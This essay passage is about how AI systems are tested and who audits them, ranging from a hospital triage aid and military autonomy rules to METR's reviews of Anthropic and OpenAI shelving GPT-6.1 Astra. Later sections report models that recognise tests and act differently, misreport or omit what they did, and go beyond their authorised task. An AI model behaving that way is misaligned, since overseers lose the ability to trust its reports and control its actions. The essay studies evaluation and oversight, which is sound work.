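A clean result means little if a dangerous system would also have passed. Kaur therefore recommends a positive control, a system that testers know to be faulty. The hospital could instruct a copy of the aid to give lower levels to patients without insurance and then run its test on that copy.

Suppose the test raises an alarm for 90% of faulty systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A faulty system would pass 10% of the time and an acceptable one 90% of the time, so a pass divides the odds of a fault by nine. If the test instead raised an alarm for 85% of acceptable systems, a pass would reduce the odds by only a third. To interpret a pass, readers therefore need testers to report how often they wrongly flag acceptable systems as well as how often they catch faulty ones. Language models can also recognise some tests and behave differently in them, so good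 behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use than the number of trials suggests.

### Does the test measure ethical behaviour?

A test can be large and sensitive and still measure the wrong thing. In *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, looking at how each one connects an abstract quality to a score. A benchmark's designers name a quality, choose a task to represent it, choose a way of scoring the task and then make a claim about the quality. Construct validity can fail at any of these steps:

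| Step | What the reviewers found | How the triage test could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Name the quality | 78% of benchmarks defined it, but almost half of those definitions were contested | "Fairness" could mean equal treatment or equal outcomes |
| Choose the task | Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks | Tidy written cases leave out confused patients and interruptions |
| Score the answers | Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | A gap between two aids may be chance |
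| Make the claim | 53% offered evidence that the benchmark was valid | A good score on written cases becomes a claim that the aid is ethical |

The review covers papers published up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so current practice may be better or worse. The reviewers also had to use judgement, and agreement between two reviewers assessing the same paper was only moderate. But the low rate of statistical testing is unlikely to be due to differences in their judgement.

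Desai and colleagues found that the format of a benchmark's questions and scoring was a better predictor of which other benchmarks would rank models similarly than the quality it was supposed to measure. Two multiple-choice tests of different qualities could therefore agree more closely than a multiple-choice test and a free-response test of the same quality. On another benchmark, models guess whether a person earns over $50,000 and lose marks if their guesses differ by race or sex. A model that knows more about real inequality may score worse, even if it would never use that knowledge against anyone.

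The hospital can look for these faults by measuring the same condition in different ways. It could ask the aid to choose a level, let it give advice in its own words, and have actors play patients. Ramaswamy and colleagues made ChatGPT Health choose a single level, although in ordinary conversation it might have said "wait until tomorrow, but call an ambulance if you get worse". If the aid did well in one format and badly in another, the hospital would have to rely on the result from the format closest to actual use.

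### Testing the nurse and the aid together

The hospital's standard concerns what happens to patients, and the nurse makes the final decision. Suppose the aid misses 4% of emergencies and nurses working alone miss 5%. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss the same patient only 0.2% of the time (0.04 × 0.05). But if nurses accept nine out of ten of the aid's wrong recommendations, both will miss at least 3.6% of emergencies. Only a trial with real nurses can show which figure is closer to the truth.

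Such a trial would compare nurses with and without the aid, and would include deliberately wrong recommendations to measure how many the nurses catch. It would also need many nurses. Twenty nurses who judge 50 cases each provide 1,000 decisions, but each nurse's habits make their decisions correlated, just as results on variants of one scenario are.

The US Department of Defense requires similar evidence for autonomous weapons. Before a weapon is fielded, the senior officials who review it under Directive 3000.09 must verify that its interface, doctrine and training have been shown to allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment. The military departments must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise that judgment.

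The US Military Academy at West Point is trying out software that scores a commander's decisions about using autonomous weapons. Cadets and the company Perceptronics Solutions developed the software, called Training Ethical Employment of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (TEELAWS), according to the US military's media service (DVIDS, 2026). A user plans an operation such as an ambush and decides which tasks to give to the weapon, to soldiers and to the commander. A statistical model gives each course of action a confidence score for compliance with the law of armed conflict. The software also identifies the circumstances that affected the score most and uses them to coach the user.

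This comes closer to testing human judgment than any measurement of a drone can, and the coaching is a sensible use of explanation. However, if the designers gave too little weight to a nearby school, the software would accurately explain a flawed score. DVIDS reports no evidence that users make better decisions afterwards. West Point could test this by having military lawyers judge new decisions by trained and untrained cadets, without telling the lawyers which cadets had been trained.

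One of the cadets, Boston Graf, said that the ethical decision is in most cases also the best tactical one. That may be true, but a test needs plenty of scenarios in which the two differ, because a commander who protects civilians only when doing so helps the mission would still do well when they coincide.

### Updates and monitoring

When the developer updates the aid, the clean trials on the old version do not establish a bound for the new one. The hospital should run both versions on the same stored cases and compare them case by case, which Miller recommends because it is more precise than comparing two averages. If the old version gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 910, the new version may have corrected 40 minor cases while getting 30 emergencies wrong that the old one handled. The hospital should also keep some cases secret and add new ones, since developers who see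 the failures may fix only those.

After a software change, Directive 3000.09 requires testers to check that critical safety features still work and to look for new "operating states", or conditions the weapon can be in. A new state may need its own tests, and changes to how the weapon moves between states may require operational testing of the whole system. The Pentagon must also monitor fielded weapons for changes in their surroundings that call for further tests. A hospital's surroundings also change, for instance when a new respiratory illness arrives.

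Monitoring the triage aid means recording its input and recommendation, what the nurse did and what happened to the patient. If a patient sent home on the aid's recommendation returns by ambulance the next day, doctors should review the case. Reviewers also have to examine recommendations that nurses overruled. When the patient recovers after a nurse overrules the aid, the records may make the aid's recommendation look safe, just as intensive care once made asthma look harmless in pneumonia patients.

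### From results to a decision

An assurance case brings this evidence together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For the triage aid, the main claim would be that the hospital may use it for adults who walk into its emergency department, with a trained nurse deciding. That depends on four narrower claims:

| Claim | Main evidence | What explanations add | What would defeat the claim |
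|---|---|---|---|
| The aid rarely recommends a dangerously low level | Trials on many separate scenarios, with an upper bound on failures | Warning signs that it notices and then dismisses | A bound above 1 in 10,000, or a cluster of failures in one condition |
| It treats similar patients equally | Paired versions of the same cases | Indirect signs of race or poverty, such as an address, for testers to vary | A difference between groups that could exceed 1 point |
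| Nurses catch its mistakes | A trial with planted errors | Reasons that nurses can check, if the trial shows that they help | Nurses who miss more emergencies with the aid than without it |
| The hospital will notice if it gets worse | Retests, monitoring and somebody with the power to suspend it | Clues to the cause of a failure | An update that nobody tested |

Explanations helped in this way in the ChatGPT Health test. In an asthma case, the tool described the patient's raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing, then played it down, citing the patient's ability to speak in full sentences. Testers can check whether this explanation was faithful by varying both details. If the recommendations change with the patient's speech but not with the carbon dioxide level, the developer knows what to repair. The repaired version would still have to pass the trials, however convincing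 its new explanations were.

The main claim depends on all four of the others, so a strong result on equal treatment cannot make up for nurses who accept every recommendation. If the hospital is 95% sure of each of the four, and its doubts about them are independent, it can be only about 81% sure that all four are true (0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81).

How sure the hospital needs to be depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other, as it did for the doctors deciding on referrals. If adopting an unsafe aid is 100 times worse than needlessly delaying a safe one, and the odds start even, the evidence has to make the aid 100 times more likely to be safe than unsafe. Kaur calculates that meeting this standard takes 915 independent trials without a failure when the test has to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and about 92,000 when it has to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%.

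With 300 scenarios, the triage aid would fail on the first claim even if testers saw no mistakes, because an upper bound of 0.5% is fifty times the hospital's limit. Before rejecting the aid for good, the hospital could run it for a year while nurses work as usual without seeing its recommendations, and have doctors compare those recommendations with what each patient turned out to need.

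## Who runs the tests, and what happens when a system fails?

The doctors who check the triage aid during that silent year could work for the hospital, for the developer or for neither. Suppose the developer offers to run the comparison free of charge and send the hospital a summary. Its staff know the aid best, but they would be marking their own product, and the hospital couldn't tell which cases they had left out. Four conditions help to decide how much weight a test deserves:

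- Independence means that the testers lose nothing if the system fails.
- Access means that they can examine the system, its data and its past failures.
- Authority means that somebody can delay or refuse the system's use after a bad result.
- Publication means that outsiders can see the result and enough of the method to dispute it.

A test that meets only some of these conditions can still mislead. An independent tester who sees only the developer's summary can check the reasoning in it but not the facts. A hospital that has already paid for the aid can easily ignore a bad result that nobody else has seen.

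### The Pentagon's operational test office

For major weapons, American law comes close to meeting all four conditions. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because members doubted the armed services would test their own weapons rigorously. The president nominates the director, and the Senate confirms the nominee. The director answers to the defence secretary rather than to the offices that buy weapons. The director also has a legal right to the department's test records and must approve the plan for operational testing.

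A major programme can't go into full production until the director has reported to the secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the weapon works in combat conditions. The director can therefore delay a weapon, but the Pentagon may still go ahead after a bad report, though members of Congress will have the report when they vote on funding.

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and to stop using contractors. He argued that it duplicated other offices' work and performed functions that no statute required. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

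The order left the director's legal powers intact, but it reduced the office's ability to use them. The office was overseeing more than 200 programmes, so each of the 46 people would have more than four to oversee. That work includes, for example, reading the test plan for a drone, noticing that the opposing force never hides its tanks, and insisting on another trial.

The legal guarantee also applies mainly to major programmes. The director can add others to the oversight list, but a cheap drone or a language model the Pentagon subscribes to may never be on it.

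### Thirty days to deploy a new model

The Department of War memo of January 2026 makes it harder to insist on testing. In it, Hegseth tells officials to eliminate "blockers" to a list of activities that includes "test and evaluation and certification". The grammar leaves unclear whether he meant obstacles that slow testing down, such as a shortage of time on test ranges, or testing itself. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which favours the second reading.

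The memo's Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, could act on either reading. It could waive the realistic testing that Directive 3000.09 requires unless a statute also requires it, but not the operational testing that the law requires of a major programme.

The memo also requires the chief digital and AI officer to arrange updates so that the military can deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Meeting this deadline is to be a primary criterion for buying models. Officials must measure how fast they deploy systems, how much people use them and how the systems affect missions. The figures for use and mission impact will largely determine which systems get more money. A measure of mission impact could include failures, but the public text doesn't require anyone to count them.

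The case for speed is serious. If a new model recognises vehicles better than the old one, a year of testing leaves soldiers with the worse tool, and an enemy may not wait. Hegseth wants continuous experiments in the field, with feedback "within days not years". Soldiers on an exercise will find faults that laboratory tests would miss. Long tests can also waste time if nobody has decided which results would stop a system.

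However, field feedback is much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If a drone marks a target beside bystanders once in 1,000 searches, a unit that flies 100 searches has about a 10% chance of seeing it. Thirty days also leave little time for trials with real operators, and a successor may arrive before the testers finish.

The latest model isn't always better behaved, either. In September, OpenAI decided not to release a model that had done worse than its predecessor on safety tests. The 30 days start at public release, so withholding a model also protects the Pentagon, but only if the supplier tests well and acts on the results.

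The memo's 30-day goal does not distinguish between uses. Officials could keep much of the benefit of fast deployment by matching the tests to how a model will be used. A model that summarises supply records could go into service within days, while one that proposes targets would wait for operational testing.

### What has NSPM-11 delivered?

President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 gives testing a larger role. In it, he ordered the defence secretary, acting through the director of the National Security Agency, and the director of national intelligence to submit standardised methods for testing AI in national security. They had 120 days, until 3 October. Common methods would let one agency use another's results. A separate roadmap on computing resources, due on 3 September, was supposed to include an AI test range, subject to funding from Congress.

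As of early December, neither the methods nor the roadmap appears to be public, and there is no public sign of a working test range. Officials may still have met the deadlines. They only had to submit the methods to two presidential advisers, who review them before publication "where appropriate", so the work may exist in classified form.

The range and the common methods matter because, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* puts it, "a standard is only as good as the means to verify it". But the methods may mostly test security. The order mentions "high-security AI systems", an intelligence agency leads the Pentagon's share of the work, and one of the two reviewers is the national cyber director. Testing whether an enemy can hack a drone wouldn't show how the drone treats civilians. The memorandum does not mention the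 operational test office.

Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil-liberties group EPIC, criticizes the memorandum for supporting constitutional rights in words only.

The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that show a repeated pattern of conduct inconsistent with its policies, though agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. A supplier whose systems were repeatedly unreliable could therefore lose its contracts. But until the government agrees on tests for reliability, unreliability will be harder to prove than a breach of the rule against disabling systems.

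### When a European company may assess itself

The EU's AI Act doesn't cover military systems. For civilian high-risk systems, it requires a conformity assessment, a procedure in which the provider shows, before selling a system, that it meets the Act's requirements. Who carries out the assessment depends on the use:

| Type of system | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, hiring and welfare | The provider |
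| Biometric uses in Annex III, such as face recognition | An outside body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards, in which case it may choose to assess itself |
| AI in products that other EU law regulates, such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under that law, often an outside body |

A company that sells a credit-scoring system therefore checks its own quality management, technical documents and development process. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark and registers the system. No outsider has to test whether the model treats women and men alike. The hospital's triage aid would probably count as a medical device and need an outside assessment.

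The outside assessor is called a notified body. National authorities check its competence and independence, and it can refuse a certificate. However, the provider chooses and pays the notified body, so a strict assessor may lose business to a lenient one.

There are reasonable arguments for self-assessment. The provider knows the system, and if outside assessment were required, a shortage of qualified assessors could keep useful products off the market for months. National authorities can also later demand documents, order a company to correct or withdraw a system, and impose fines. But if the provider tested for the wrong thing, an authority may not discover this until the system has harmed people.

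The harmonised standards are meant to make such assessments less subjective. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, and a standard can specify how to measure and report it. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

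The Commission asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, was about quality management. The delay was one reason legislators postponed the Act's high-risk rules in July 2026. Without harmonised standards, a provider of face recognition can't choose self-assessment. A provider of credit scoring still assesses itself, but has only the Act's general wording to go by.

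Even a finished quality-management standard could require a company to look for bias and record what it finds without setting a limit on the difference between groups.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

AI developers have begun to let outsiders examine their safety claims, though largely on terms the developers negotiate. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's models as of 15 July. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that misalignment, in which models act on aims their developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm.

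Jurkovic and colleagues thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. It included examples, missing from the public version, that led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

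A reviewer who depends on a company's report can miss whatever the company has missed. The Russian technology site iXBT describes an example in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026). From May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not work on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors gave Anthropic feedback on its models. An internal setting had switched off both the filters and the logs. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not treat these platforms as a source of risk.

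After discovering the problem, Anthropic used one of its models to search the 133 million conversations from that period. The model flagged 1,197 as suspicious. Staff found no clearly malicious use, but the company said the discovery made other unknown problems more likely. An outside reviewer would have needed access to the platforms themselves to find the fault before Anthropic did.

METR had much deeper access for its November review of the risk from AI that automates research. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed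 Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

This time Anthropic did redact information. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR saying that the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed METR's conclusions about risk. METR was at least allowed to disclose this. Readers therefore got a better-informed conclusion than in October, but less of the evidence needed to check it.

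METR's independence is also disputed. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it free access to their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, points out that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR has still criticised Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in the February report was inadequate, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a "no".

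Gyges's other objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer. Neither review could have delayed a model. The October review appeared 97 days after the date the risk report covers.

### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's own testers had the authority that METR lacked. The company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October.

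GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). However, it was better at persisting when a task became hard (NDTV Profit, *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*). Saachi Jain, who heads OpenAI's safety systems, spoke of a trade-off. A model that persists at a task may also have more chances to overstep its limits.

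This is good evidence that an internal test can have serious consequences, but outsiders can't tell how strict the test was. The model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, and Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not name those evaluations.

The lack of detail became more important in November, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its system card, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. GPT-6.1 had fallen short partly because of how it reported its work. OpenAI may have fixed the worst of the problem and judged the rest acceptable. To check this, outsiders would need the pass mark and the scores of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests.

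The new model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. So when a model recognises a test, the results don't always overstate how well it behaves in real use.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz describes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people working inside the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

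These terms are better than no outside assessment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have the same access as employees, but the agreements give them much less. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, so the company would still decide alone whether a model like GPT-6.1 meets its standard.

No arrangement meets all four conditions:

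| Arrangement | Independence | Access | Authority | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's operational test office | Separate from the buyers, but the secretary can cut its staff | Legal right to records | Can delay major programmes | Reports to Congress |
| Self-assessment in the EU | None | Full | The provider decides; authorities can act later | Declaration and registration, but not full test results |
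| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Unpaid, but relies on the company for access | One report in October; internal data and interviews in November | None | Public, subject to Anthropic's redactions |
| OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | None | Full | Stopped the release | General findings, without the tests or pass mark |

The testers with the fullest access usually work for the organisation that wants to use or sell the system. Publication is the easiest condition to improve, and Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it should come first. Companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring risk, and they need to see the evidence to develop them.

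### Who may change the standard afterwards?

Any of these tests loses much of its value if an organisation that fails it can change the threshold for passing. Anthropic's August report lists thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons that have both changed since its previous risk report. According to iXBT, the biological threshold used to cover models that significantly help attackers, and now covers only those that can functionally replace scarce human expertise.

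Anthropic wrote both thresholds and can change its safety policy at any time, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, chief executive Dario Amodei defended the latest version as necessary for flexibility. Critics object that this version dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was under control.

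Being able to revise standards is useful because early ones are often wrong. A threshold may flag harmless models, or a test may measure the wrong thing. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a revision corrects the standard or excuses a failure when the developer writes the standard, runs the test and changes the pass mark.

The Pentagon has a similar conflict of interest. It writes Directive 3000.09, tests weapons against it, and can revise or waive much of it. The EU separates these roles better because a company can't rewrite the Act. However, industry experts do help write the harmonised standards.

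An organisation can reduce the problem by deciding in advance who may change a standard. Suppose the triage aid's trials put the upper bound on dangerous recommendations at 1 in 5,000 patients, twice the hospital's limit. The manager who chose the aid proposes raising the limit to match, which would allow 16 such recommendations a year instead of 8. There may be a good reason, for instance if nurses working alone make 40 such mistakes a year.

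Even so, a committee with no stake in the purchase should make the decision and publish its reasons. The hospital should report that the aid failed under the old limit and passed under the new one, and reconsider any rival aid it rejected under the old limit.
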